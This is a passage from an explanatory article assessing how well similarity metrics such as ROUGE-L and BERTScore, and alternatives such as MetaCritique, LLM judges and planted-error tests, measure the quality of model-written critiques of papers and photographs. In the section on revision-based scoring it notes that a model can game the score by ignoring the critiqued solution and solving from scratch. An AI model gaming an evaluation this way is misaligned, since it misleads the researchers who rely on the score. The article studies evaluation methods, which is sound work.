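The metrics should have easily separated comments that passed the first two checks from those that failed, because a comment passes by covering the same topics as the human comment. Yet for most models, passing comments had a lower average BERTScore than failing ones. The checks are also imperfect. They rely on an automatic topic tagger, and two human evaluators agreed with the Specification check only about half the time.

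The result for Evidence looks much better. Passing comments had BERTScores 6 to 16 points higher than failing ones. The published table has 0.00 for the failing comments of a 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, but this must be an error. The 105 comments that reached the check averaged 63.07 and the 68 that passed averaged 66.33, so the other 37 must have averaged about 57, which fits the pattern.

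A likely reason, which the researchers also suggest, is that people and language models both support their points with details from the paper. A comment that cites a particular dataset or experiment will share more words with a human comment that does the same. BERTScore may therefore be rewarding content specific to the paper, as in the mismatched-reference test. The check also partly measures resemblance, because it covers whether the evidence matches what the human reviewer would have used.

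ROUGE-L is hard to treat as a measure of good evidence, because it fell when models successfully rewrote comments that had failed the Evidence check. Each model got a second attempt at its failed comments, and for all twelve models the successful rewrites had a lower average ROUGE-L than the drafts they replaced. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average fell from 14.44 to 5.24. BERTScore rose for some models and fell for others. The groups were small, with between 2 and 24 successful rewrites per model, but the drop in ROUGE-L was consistent. A rewrite can replace invented evidence with real evidence that the human reviewer didn't mention, and that improvement doesn't raise its ROUGE score.

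Rewrites that fixed a Specification failure usually raised BERTScore. This is limited evidence that BERTScore measures review quality, because the second attempt used a more detailed list of the human comment's topics.

The same paper also compares complete reviews. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote reviews with and without the topics and labels from the human review. The extra information raised ROUGE-L from about 15.3 to 16.7 and BERTScore from about 63.9 to 65.5. But an LLM judge found the reviews written without it more technically accurate in 65% of comparisons, and those written with it in only 26%. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the extra information also raised the scores, and the judge preferred the reviews written with it 78% of the time. Higher similarity scores can therefore accompany either a better or a worse verdict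 from the judge, depending on which model writes the review.

### Which faults could a similarity score register?

*LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied bad reviews more directly. For its dataset, ReviewCritique, experts read human and generated reviews segment by segment, labelled the deficient segments and explained what was wrong with them. The faults included misunderstandings of the paper under review, requests for work outside its scope and superficial comments that could apply to almost any paper.

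Similarity scores have a better chance of detecting generic comments than any other fault. "The experiments could be more extensive" contains nothing specific to one paper, so its score should fall only slightly when the references are replaced with reviews of another paper. A review full of such comments can still score reasonably well against its own references, because human reviewers write generic sentences too. The fall in the mismatched-reference test is therefore more informative than the score itself.

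The scores have trouble identifying requests outside a paper's scope. If a review of a paper on English text demands experiments in forty languages, the words that don't match the human reviews lower its precision, but a reasonable request that the human reviewers didn't think of would lower it too.

A misunderstanding might not lower the score. Suppose the authors tested their method on three datasets. A human reviewer writes "the authors test on three datasets, which is too few", and a generated review says "the authors test on one dataset, which is too few". The generated sentence is false, but it shares most of its words with the human reviewer's.

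The scores have a similar problem with unearned praise, because a review that repeats a paper's claims as strengths will use the same technical terms as a human reviewer who examined those claims and found them convincing. Teo and colleagues suggest that language models produce strengths more easily because authors usually advertise them. In their user study, authors who had submitted their papers to MLR agreed with 92% of the strengths they responded to, but only 68% of the weaknesses. Authors have a reason to reject criticism, so the other 32% of the weaknesses weren't necessarily wrong, and someone would have to check them against the papers to find out.

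The human references can contain the same faults. The ReviewCritique experts labelled deficient segments in both human and generated reviews. If a human reviewer misread the paper, a generated review that repeats the mistake matches more of the reference's words, and one that gets the point right may match fewer. Best-reference scoring doesn't prevent this, because it selects the human review closest to the generated one, whether or not that human review is correct.

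## Do higher scores mean better critiques of photographs and art?

Higher scores do not reliably indicate better critiques. In two studies from 2026, models with similar ROUGE scores and BERTScores got very different ratings for usefulness, and in one of them the two models that people rated highest had the lowest scores of the five compared. With critiques of photographs, a researcher can also hide the photograph from the model, leave the photographer's description in place and see whether the score falls, a test that is harder to run on peer reviews.

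### Nine models and three human comments per photograph

*Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,227 posts from r/photocritique, a Reddit forum where photographers share a picture and ask for advice. Its list of candidate posts came from the dataset behind *Understanding Aesthetics with Language* (2022). The references for each photograph were its three highest-voted comments, which averaged 54 words.

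Eight open-weight models and GPT-5.5 each wrote three critiques of every photograph. The main prompt told the model to act as an experienced photographer and write 50 to 150 words. Ghiasvand and colleagues scored each critique against the human comment it matched best, then averaged the scores. As a baseline for human agreement, they scored each human comment against the other two, which gave a ROUGE-L of 0.147 and a rescaled BERTScore of 0.114. People who comment on the same photograph therefore share little wording. For 8% of the photographs, the human BERTScore baseline was below zero, so the three comments were less alike than random sentences from the web.

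Ghiasvand and colleagues also measured the similarity of *sentence embeddings*, which represent a whole critique as one list of numbers and mostly capture its topic. For six of the models, four LLM judges compared a generated critique with a human one for each of 100 photographs and chose the more useful. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the judges chose the model's critique, averaged over the four:

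| Critiques by | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Sentence embeddings | Judged more useful than the human comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.142 | 0.099 | 0.621 | 33.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.128 | 0.074 | 0.615 | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.641 | 74.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.147 | 0.103 | 0.648 | 80.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.139 | 0.085 | 0.632 | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.649 | 94.2% |
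| People | 0.147 | 0.114 | 0.514 | – |

Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model, has the same BERTScore as GPT-5.5 and almost the same ROUGE-L. Yet the judges preferred GPT-5.5's critique to the human comment nearly three times as often as they preferred Qwen2-VL-7B's.

The judges disagreed about the small models. GPT-4o preferred InternVL3-8B's critiques to the human ones in 81% of pairs, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 9% of the same pairs. But all four judges preferred the four larger models' critiques to the human ones more often than they did either small model's. Every judge therefore placed GPT-5.5 above Qwen2-VL-7B, though by different margins. No people rated usefulness in this study, so the four judges could share a preference that photographers don't.

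All nine models scored above the human baseline on sentence embeddings, but none did on ROUGE-L or BERTScore. A researcher who reported only one of these measures could conclude that the models are better or worse than human critics, depending on the measure. Generated critiques had one more reference to match than human critiques did, but that doesn't explain the split. When Ghiasvand and colleagues used two references for every critique, human or generated, no model moved to the other side of the baseline.

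### Shorter critiques get higher scores

Ghiasvand and colleagues then varied the length that the prompt asked for. Gemma-4-31B's results were:

| Words requested | Average words written | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 380.5 | 0.101 | −0.073 |
| 50–150 | 121.5 | 0.147 | 0.103 |
| 30–60 | 49.4 | 0.163 | 0.164 |
| 20–45 | 37.1 | 0.163 | 0.175 |

Gemma's critiques scored well below the human baseline on both metrics at about 380 words and above it at 37. The prompt without a word limit also left out the instruction to act as an experienced photographer, so the first row differs from the others in more than length. The other three prompts differ only in word range, and BERTScore still rose from 0.103 to 0.175 across them. Both scores rose for all seven models that Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this way.

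Much of the rise in ROUGE-L comes from how the metric treats texts of unequal length. The judges did not generally find the shorter critiques better. When the limit fell from 50–150 words to 30–60, their average preference for Gemma's critiques over the human ones dropped from 80.2% to 60.8%. For Qwen2-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B too, ROUGE-L and BERTScore rose while the average preference fell.

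Some of that fall may reflect a bias towards longer text. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the two small models' critiques slightly more often when they were short (for Qwen2-VL-7B, 15% of the time instead of 11%). The experiment therefore can't establish that shortening made the critiques worse, but it shows that a developer can raise both scores considerably by changing one number in the prompt.

### The wrong photograph, or none at all

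Ghiasvand and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on the photograph, using 500 of the posts. They kept the correct title and description but gave the model a different post's photograph in one condition and no photograph in another. They scored all the critiques against the human comments on the correct photograph.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.651 on sentence-embedding similarity with the right photograph, 0.541 with the wrong one and 0.579 with none. Across all the models and prompts in this test, scores averaged 0.104 higher with the right photograph than with a wrong one, but only about 0.03 higher than with none. LLaVA-1.6, a small model, scored slightly higher without the photograph (0.603) than with it (0.598). Most of the similarity therefore comes from the photographer's text, which the human critics had also read, and from a general style of critique. A wrong photograph lowered scores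 more than a missing one, presumably because the model then described things that weren't in the right one.

The BERTScore results with the main prompt were less regular:

| Model | Right photograph | Wrong photograph | No photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.103 | 0.079 | 0.037 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.099 | 0.070 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.097 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.056 | 0.043 | 0.090 |

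Critiques scored higher when the model was given the right photograph instead of the wrong one in 22 of 23 combinations of model and prompt, so BERTScore does depend on the image. But the average difference was only 0.019. Gemma's score fell by about 0.025 when it was given the wrong photograph. Reducing the requested length from 50–150 words to 20–45 raised its score by 0.072, about three times as large a change.

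Unlike the embedding scores, BERTScore was higher for both Gemma and GPT-5.5 with a wrong photograph than with no photograph. Differences in length or phrasing could have caused this, since BERTScore is sensitive to both.

The fall is also much smaller than the one Chang and colleagues found when they scored peer reviews against reviews of other papers. A rescaled difference of 0.019 is about 0.3 points on the raw 100-point scale, while their falls were about 2 points. A smaller fall would be expected, because the model could still learn what the right picture was about from the photographer's description. A fairer comparison with peer review would give the model only a paper's title and abstract and measure how much the score falls.

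### Same subject, different advice

Two people also read 150 pairs of critiques, each with one by a model and one by a person, and rated how much the two had in common, ignoring length and style. The average rating was 2.59, where 2 meant "mostly different" and 3 meant "half similar". Qwen3.5-397B's critiques were closest to the human ones, at 2.81, followed by InternVL3-8B at 2.52 and Qwen2-VL-7B at 2.43.

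ROUGE-L and BERTScore both rank Qwen2-VL-7B first of these three models, but the two raters found Qwen3.5-397B's critiques the most similar to the human ones. So the scores may be poor measures even of whether two critiques make the same points, let alone whether the points are good. The two raters gave the same rating to only 32% of the pairs, so small differences are unreliable. But all four LLM judges rated the same pairs and also found Qwen3.5-397B's critiques the most similar to the human ones.

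The models differ from people partly in how much they try to cover. In 2022, *Understanding Aesthetics with Language* noted that many generated critiques only expressed a preference, such as "nice photo". Current models have almost the opposite habit. Ghiasvand and colleagues searched the critiques for words related to seven aspects of a photograph:

| Aspect | Human comments | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
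| Composition | 48% | 99% |
| Lighting | 23% | 78% |
| Colour | 22% | 69% |
| Mood | 11% | 64% |

The word search exaggerates the gap, because people often discuss an aspect without naming it. One commenter advised panning to the left so that a butterfly would face into the picture, which is advice about composition but uses none of the listed words. When GPT-4o labelled a sample of critiques, it found mood in 49% of the human comments, compared with 13% for the word search. Even by these labels, the models covered most aspects more often than people did.

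Broad coverage could raise a critique's similarity score, since a text that mentions everything will probably share some vocabulary with whatever point a human critic made. The models also repeated themselves. Three critiques of one photograph by the same model had an average embedding similarity between 0.80 and 0.96, compared with 0.44 for three human comments. Best-reference scoring hides this repetition because all three critiques can match the same human comment. When Ghiasvand and colleagues required each critique to match a different comment, Qwen2-VL-7B's BERTScore fell from 0.099 to 0.040, while the human baseline fell from 0.114 to 0.069.

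As with peer reviews, the references can contain mistakes. In one example, a photographer posted a picture of wood-burned art that a friend wanted to sell, and parts of the pieces were out of focus. One commenter suggested a narrower aperture, which brings more of the scene into focus. Another noticed the same problem but recommended a wider aperture, which would make it worse. Qwen2-VL-7B described the blur as "a pleasing bokeh effect", while GPT-5.5 and Gemma recommended a narrower aperture.

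### When people rated the critiques

Ghiasvand and colleagues had no human ratings of quality. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected some in *AesCanvas*, for longer critiques of photographs, paintings and virtual images such as game scenes. They computed ROUGE-L and BERTScore for twelve models on 6,000 questions about images, each with one reference answer. Two people then rated the answers that five of these models gave to 100 randomly chosen questions.

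The raters considered whether a critique relied on visible evidence, was specific, used suitable criteria and offered useful analysis. Each critique started with 1 point and gained another for each of these four qualities in which it was strong relative to the other critiques of the same image. Claude Opus 5 also rated the critiques from 1 to 5, without seeing the reference.

| Model | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Human rating | Claude's rating |
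|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.250 | 0.699 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.210 | 0.669 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| ArtiMuse | 0.271 | 0.718 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned | 0.297 | 0.722 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| ArtQuant | 0.280 | 0.716 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

These BERTScores are not rescaled and come from a different language model, so they can't be compared with those for the Reddit comments.

The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL had the highest ROUGE-L of the five but a human rating of only 2.5, while GPT-5.2 had the lowest ROUGE-L and a rating of 3.9. Hu and colleagues don't report a correlation, but their table has enough data to calculate Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The human ratings have a correlation of −0.8 with ROUGE-L and −0.6 with BERTScore.

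### How much can five models show?

These correlations don't establish that a lower score means a better critique, because they come from only five models. With five models, a random ordering would produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.8, in either direction, about 13% of the time, and one at least as strong as −0.6 about 35% of the time.

Two of the five models, Gemini and GPT-5.2, are large commercial models, and the other three are small models trained on aesthetic critiques. Of the ten pairs of models, six compare a commercial model with a small one, and ROUGE-L and BERTScore both rank all six differently from people. Of the other four pairs, ROUGE-L ranks two as people did and BERTScore three. So the negative correlations mostly reflect one difference, between large general models and small specialised ones, and five models are too few to tell whether other models would show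 the same pattern.

It didn't recur in the study of Reddit comments. Across that study's six models, the same calculation gives correlations with the judges' average preferences of 0.43 for ROUGE-L and 0.29 for BERTScore. Those numbers are also too uncertain to rely on, and the judges were LLMs instead of people. Together, the two studies suggest that the scores carry little information about which of these models writes better critiques. Sentence embeddings did better in both, with correlations of 0.77 for the Reddit comments and 0.67 for *AesCanvas*, even though much of the similarity they measure doesn't depend on the photograph.

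Another reason for caution is that language models produced the references. A version of Google's Gemini chose which aspects of each image to discuss, and GLM wrote the questions and answers. Hu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL on text from the same process, so it learned to write like the references. Training raised its ROUGE-L from 0.232 to 0.297 but lowered its sentence-embedding similarity from 0.827 to 0.787. Its answers also shrank from 199 words to 121, close to the references' average of roughly 130, and that change alone would raise ROUGE-L. Nobody rated the original Qwen3-VL's critiques, so it isn't clear whether training made them better or worse.

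Without this model, the correlations are still negative, at −0.8 and −0.6 for the remaining four models. GPT-5.2's answers were only about 5% longer than the references, so length doesn't explain its low scores. It may have written in a different style or made different points.

Only two people rated the critiques, and each score is relative to four specific other critiques. The ratings cover 100 questions, while the published metric averages cover 6,000, so the correlations compare results on different sets of questions. The correlations also don't show whether the metrics can identify the better of two individual critiques. Claude's ratings put the models in nearly the same order as the two raters did, which makes it less likely that the human ranking merely reflects their personal tastes.

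Hu and colleagues conclude that similarity to a reference captures only part of a critique's quality. They say their results don't make such metrics generally invalid.

Both studies used critiques much shorter than most peer reviews. BERTScore can usually process the whole text at these lengths, so its token limit can't explain the weak results. Comments on photographs also rarely begin with the long summary that makes a peer review easy to match to its paper.

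### Other studies of art criticism

Simple measures of a text are sometimes useful. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared four automatic measures with expert ratings of 450 art critiques. The measures correlated with the ratings at 0.27 to 0.53. The best one checked how many of an artistic tradition's main concepts a critique mentioned, and the weakest combined the critique's length with its number of sentences. None of them was ROUGE or BERTScore, and none compared the critique with a reference. The experts also rated coverage, which gives a keyword count an advantage. Even so, these correlations, based on 450 critiques, are much better established than any based on five models.

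Reference-based scores may make more sense when critiques follow a fixed format. *CArtBench* (2026) asks models to write about 86 Chinese artworks under four headings: background, content, artistic characteristics and overall evaluation. Experts wrote the references under the same headings. There are fewer correct things to write about a painting's background than about its merits, so a low score for background is more likely to indicate a real omission. *CArtBench* combines several metrics into one score, weighting BERTScore at 45% and ROUGE-L at 20%, but it also uses expert ratings because the metrics may not detect whether the image supports an interpretation.

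Other researchers draw stronger conclusions from similarity. *Fine-Tuning a Large Vision-Language Model for Artwork's Scoring and Critique* (2026) treats a sentence-embedding similarity of about 0.80 to experts' comments as a sign that the model has its own ideas about the paintings, arguing that copying would have scored above 0.85. The score can't establish that, because a generic critique in the experts' vocabulary could get the same score. The tests without photographs show how similar such text can be.

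In *HanMoVLM*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used BERTScore to train a model that grades Chinese paintings and explains its grades. Part of the model's reward was the BERTScore between its explanation and a reference that another language model had written and experts had checked. The trained model had a BERTScore of 0.560 and gave the correct grade 46.7% of the time, compared with 0.376 and 21.5% for the same 8-billion-parameter model given an expert-style prompt instead of the training.

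But nearly all of the rise in BERTScore came from an earlier training stage, in which the model learned to imitate the reference explanations. Using BERTScore as part of the reward then added only 0.007. Among models without this training, a higher BERTScore didn't go with better grading. A 4-billion-parameter version of InternVL-3.5 had a BERTScore of 0.344 and graded 13.8% of the paintings correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.310 and graded 36.8% correctly.

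## What measures the quality of a critique better?

Some methods check a critique's individual points, and others test what happens when someone acts on it. Both come closer to measuring quality than ROUGE and BERTScore do, but neither is reliable enough to use alone. Several methods also compare the critique with a reference, so they give little or no credit for a valid point that the reference lacks.

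### Checking points for truth

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, introduced MetaCritique, which splits a critique into *atomic information units*, the smallest statements that make sense on their own. For example, "the sample is small and comes from one city" contains two. They developed it for critiques of answers that language models had given to questions. It has three steps:

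1. GPT-4 writes a correct answer to the question and a reference critique of the answer under discussion.
2. GPT-4 splits the candidate critique and the reference critique into units.
3. GPT-4 judges each unit. For precision, it decides whether each unit of the candidate is true. For recall, it decides whether the candidate states or implies each unit of the reference.

Precision here has a different meaning from precision in ROUGE, where a word counts only if it also occurs in the reference. Suppose a generated review of a paper makes five points, and the reference review makes six:

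| Generated point | True? | In the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| The sample is too small | yes | yes |
| The paper omits an earlier method | yes | yes |
| All the data come from one city | yes | no |
| The code is unavailable | yes | no |
| The authors tested on their training data | no | no |

Four of the review's five points are true, so precision is 0.80. The review covers two of the six reference points, so recall is 0.33 and F1 is 0.47. Measuring only agreement with the reference would lower precision to 2/5, or 0.40, and F1 to 0.36, because the two valid new objections would count as errors along with the false one.

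Recall still favours the points that the reference happens to contain. Adding another true point that the reference lacks would raise the review's F1 only from 0.47 to 0.48, while adding one of the reference's other points would raise it to about 0.63. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that recall doesn't suit creative tasks, because nobody could collect every good suggestion. Peer reviews and comments on photographs have the same problem.

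To validate MetaCritique, postgraduate students answered the same yes-or-no questions as GPT-4 about critiques of 100 answers. GPT-4 agreed with the students on 85% to 89% of the units, about as often as the students agreed with each other. For machine-written critiques, MetaCritique's F1 had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with the scores calculated from the students' answers. When GPT-4 instead rated each critique from 1 to 7, the correlation was 0.39.

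That comparison favors MetaCritique because the students used the same units and the same GPT-4 references. It shows that GPT-4 can carry out the procedure about as well as a person, but not that the procedure measures what people value in a critique. In a second, more independent experiment, GPT-4 revised each answer twice, using a different critique each time. Both human raters and GPT-4 tended to prefer the revision based on the critique with the higher F1.

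The GPT-4 references may also put short critiques at a disadvantage. Human critiques had the highest precision of any group, 83%, but their F1 was 64%. AUTO-J, a small model trained to write critiques, had lower precision, 76%, but a higher F1, 71%. On average, the human critiques contained 3.3 units and the references contained 7.0, so the human critics may have lost recall by mentioning only what they thought important.

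### Matching comments, and giving them weights

Chang and colleagues match whole comments in a separate test of TreeReview, their peer-review system. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts the main criticisms from all the human reviews of a paper and merges duplicates, leaving an average of 9.5 per paper. It then pairs generated and human comments that might make the same point, and judges each pair separately. A pair counts as a match if the comments are at least moderately related and the generated one is at least as specific as the human one.

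Precision is the share of generated comments with a match, and recall is the share of human comments with one. A version of the Jaccard index combines them. If G and H are the numbers of generated and human comments, and M is the average of the numbers matched on each side, then:

$$J = \frac{M}{G + H - M}$$

In the example above, this is 2/(5 + 6 − 2), or 0.22. Merging the human comments also avoids a limit of best-reference scoring, which counts matches with only one reviewer.

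Chang and colleagues also computed a simpler measure, which takes the embedding similarity between each comment and its closest counterpart and averages the results. They compared TreeReview with a single direct prompt and with MARG, a system in which several language models share the work of reviewing. The scores, out of 100, were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Jaccard | Embedding F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
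| Direct prompt | 9.5 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 48.1 |
| MARG | 13.4 | 24.0 | 9.6 | 49.4 |
| TreeReview | 32.1 | 21.7 | 15.3 | 48.8 |

The Jaccard scores differ by a factor of almost three, while the embedding scores differ by less than 1.4 points. The embedding measure has the same weakness as BERTScore, because every comment gets some credit from its closest counterpart even if the two make different points. People preferred TreeReview's comments to MARG's by 57.5% to 42.5%, which fits the Jaccard scores better, but the margin is narrow and covers only 20 papers.

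Precision in this test measures whether comments agree with the reviewers', not whether they are true. About 68% of TreeReview's comments had no match, and the test can't determine how many of those were wrong and how many were good points the reviewers missed.

Counting matches also treats a fatal flaw and a spelling mistake as equally important. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for long answers to questions. A language model breaks the reference answer into points and gives each a weight of 3, 2 or 1. It then decides whether the candidate answer covers each point fully, partly or not at all, and whether the answer contradicts any of them.

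Suppose a reference critique makes a critical point (weight 3) that the evidence doesn't support the main claim, a moderate point (weight 2) about the sample, and a minor point (weight 1) about a figure. A candidate makes the two lesser points but says that the evidence does support the claim. Its weighted coverage is (2 + 1)/6, or 0.5, and its contradiction penalty is 3/6, or 0.5. The missing "not" would barely change the ROUGE score of a long critique, but here the candidate loses half the available credit and also receives a large penalty for reversing the verdict.

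On a task called PaperAssist, weighted coverage had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with GPT-4o's rankings of the answers, compared with −0.35 for ROUGE-L. The test used only answers that GPT-4o had ranked far apart, which made it easier than ranking similar answers. Because the rankings came from a model, the result is little evidence of how well either metric agrees with people.

### Is the critique specific to the work?

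A critique that would fit almost any work is rarely useful. Du and colleagues, who built the dataset of deficient review segments, proposed a measure of specificity called ITF-IDF, which Chang and colleagues also use. It requires no reference text and gives a high score to a comment that is unlike the other comments in the same review and unlike the comments on other papers.

Let W be the number of papers and m_j the number of comments on paper j. O_ij is roughly the number of comments on that paper that resemble comment i, including comment i itself, and R_ij is roughly the number of papers with a comment like it. The score is:

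$$\text{ITF-IDF} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=1}^{W}\frac{1}{m_j}\sum_{i=1}^{m_j}\log\frac{m_j}{O_{ij}}\,\log\frac{W}{R_{ij}}$$

The counts are rough because a similar comment adds its cosine similarity instead of 1. Chang and colleagues ignore similarities below 0.5.

Suppose there are 80 papers with five comments each. If a comment resembles none of the others, its score is log 5 × log 80, or 7.05 with natural logarithms. "The experiments could be more extensive" might have a counterpart with a similarity of 0.8 on 40 other papers, which makes R = 1 + 40 × 0.8 = 33 and lowers the score to 1.43. If all five comments on a paper are identical, each scores 0.

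ITF-IDF doesn't measure whether a comment is true or relevant. A complaint about mislabelled proteins in a review of a traffic paper would score 7.05, because no other review would contain it. In Chang and colleagues' results, a version of MARG without its final refinement stage had the highest ITF-IDF, 5.37 compared with TreeReview's 4.62, but only 6% of its comments matched a human comment. The score also rises with the number of comments. Twenty distinct comments on a paper would each score 13.1 instead of 7.05, so a fair comparison needs lists of similar length.

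A retrieval test measures specificity in another way, by asking whether a generated review is closer to its own reference than to the references for all the other works. Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026), in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, used it on reviews of stories, which covered 14 criteria such as pacing and character development. For each criterion, they turned the generated reviews p and the references r into embeddings of length 1 and computed the share of N stories for which the closest reference was the right one:

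$$\text{R@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_j\; \mathbf{p}_i\cdot\mathbf{r}_j = i\right]$$

This is a much harder version of the mismatched-reference test. One of their models, based on Qwen3-8B, picked the right reference from about 5,000 an average of 46% of the time, compared with 0.02% for random guessing.

The result varied from 73% for perspective and voice to 23% for emotional flexibility, but a low figure doesn't necessarily mean the reviews were bad. Reviews of a story's emotional range may sound alike whatever the story. The model's numerical scores for emotional flexibility agreed fairly well with the reference scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.67 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On structural flexibility, the model did better on retrieval, at 36%, but its kappa was only 0.15.

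Retrieval scores also depend on the number of references, because a smaller pool has fewer wrong ones to choose from. Models that wrote out their reasoning first scored slightly higher but failed to finish many of their reports, so Liu and colleagues warn that the scores aren't comparable. Language models also wrote the references, and another model judged only 73% of a sample faithful to the story. A review could therefore pass the test by repeating a mistake in its reference. It could perhaps also pass just by naming the right characters.

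### Asking a language model to judge

An LLM judge can read the work and rate the critique directly, so it can in principle recognise a good point that no human reviewer made. But judges are much more reliable when they also have a good reference critique.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CriticEval*, had human experts correct critiques drafted by GPT-4 and used the results as references. They then asked several models to rate other critiques, with and without the references, and computed the Spearman correlation with human ratings:

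| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude Instant | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The corresponding figure for people was 0.79 on average. With a reference, GPT-4 showed no sign of giving longer critiques higher scores. Across all the models tested, however, the average correlation was 0.23 for critiques of mathematics and code but only 0.03 for critiques of translations, summaries and other ordinary text. Many of those models were weak, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that a judge that works on mathematics will also work on essays.

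These judges are old, but newer ones also benefit from a reference. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 49 machine-written critiques, each comparing two answers to a prompt, and labelled each critique correct or incorrect. A judge either decided directly whether a critique was correct, or extracted the core arguments from it and from a human critique and measured how far they overlapped. Comparing arguments raised accuracy from 73% to 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 49% to 86% for GPT-5 mini and from 27% to 73% for GPT-4o mini. Similarly, *RAVEL* (2026) found that on writing tasks, a good reference contributed more to a judge's agreement with people than the judge's scoring instructions did.

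Matching core arguments can still penalize a critique for sound arguments that the human critic didn't make, though. Wang and colleagues report that when Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the better of two answers, its critique was flawed about 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They counted a critique as flawed if its arguments were too unlike the human critic's, so those figures may include some sound critiques.

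The evidence on judges of academic writing is mixed. In *ScholarPeer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings of peer reviews had a Pearson correlation of 0.53 with experts' ratings on 100 papers. The paper also argues that length bias is not a concern, because its system's reviews won while averaging 597 words, compared with 2,156 for a rival's. This is good evidence that length didn't decide the result, but the judge could still have favoured longer reviews, which would have reduced the margin of the win.

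*LitReview Arena* (2026) found a much more serious failure with drafts of literature reviews. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but a Qwen judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses, as in chess, and a gap that large means the judge would almost always prefer GPT-5.2's draft. The same judge agreed moderately with experts on whether a draft covered the expected papers (a correlation of 0.55), so it may be safe to use for one question but not for another.

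The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) lists other recurring biases, including favoring a text because it comes first or second and favoring the judge's own writing. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) adds that judges can differ in severity and in how they use the rating scale, so one overall agreement figure isn't enough. On critiques of photographs, four judges disagreed widely about the same small models.

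Some precautions are easy to take. When testing models on pairs of answers, Lan and colleagues counted a choice as correct only if the model made it with the answers in both orders. Wu and colleagues describe a pipeline that accepts a result only if two different models agree. Neither precaution helps if the judges share a bias, so researchers still need to check a sample of the results against the judgments of people who know the subject.

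### Does the critique work?

A more direct test is whether a critique finds a known error. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert errors into peer-reviewed papers, with each error undermining one of the paper's main claims. This produced 713 paper-error pairs. Each model tested then listed the passages it considered most likely to contain the error. GPT-5, the best of them, included the correct passage in its first ten guesses 39.1% of the time.

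Testing whether a critique finds a planted error doesn't depend on how a human reviewer would have worded the criticism. But the test gives no credit for finding other real faults, and a model that finds the error by listing ten passages may be raising nine false alarms. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the ones scientists make. Teo and colleagues' system, for instance, did much better on planted contradictions than on withdrawn papers.

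Another test is whether a critique leads to a better revision. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models solutions to mathematics and multiple-choice problems and asked them to write a critique and then a corrected solution. A critique scores 1 if the corrected solution is right and 0 otherwise.

Some benchmarks checked only whether a critique gave the right verdict on the solution. When people rated critiques from one such benchmark, 81.3% had the right verdict. But 26.0% of all the critiques had the right verdict and were still of low quality, which is almost a third of those the benchmark counted as good. Another 14.6% were of high quality despite the wrong verdict.

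When a critique is scored by the correction that follows it, a model can score well by ignoring the solution it was given and solving the problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues adjusted their instructions and checked the outputs to limit this. But the same model writes both the critique and the correction, so the score still partly measures its mathematical ability.

Giving every critique to the same reviser makes the comparison fairer. Lan and colleagues had InternLM2-20B, an open-weight model, revise solutions to mathematics and coding problems. It got 7% of them right with feedback from Llama 2 70B, 10% with its own feedback and 50.5% with feedback that human experts had checked. GPT-4 had drafted the expert-checked feedback with access to the correct answers, so part of the gain could come from hints about those answers.

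They also tried revision without any feedback. Averaged over the models they tested, 14.4% of these revisions were correct, compared with 13.0% when the models used their own feedback. A poor critique can therefore be worse than none, and without this baseline, researchers could credit the critique with an improvement that the reviser would have made anyway.

A revised essay or photograph can't be checked against a right answer, as a mathematics solution can, so someone has to judge it. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) uses such judgments to train a critic. A second model writes several revisions from each critique, and the critic gets a reward when its critiques lead to revisions that a judge prefers. For a photograph, a researcher could have the same editor rework the picture after reading each critique and ask photographers which result they prefer. This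 wouldn't measure the value of advice that the editor can't act on, such as to come back when the light is better.

### Which methods still penalise a valid new point?

A method can need a reference without penalising a new point. The difference matters most when the critic knows more than the reference's author.

| Method | Needs a reference critique? | Effect of adding a valid point that the reference lacks |
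|---|---|---|
| Comment matching, precision | yes | lowers the score |
| MetaCritique, precision | no | raises the score, unless it is already perfect |
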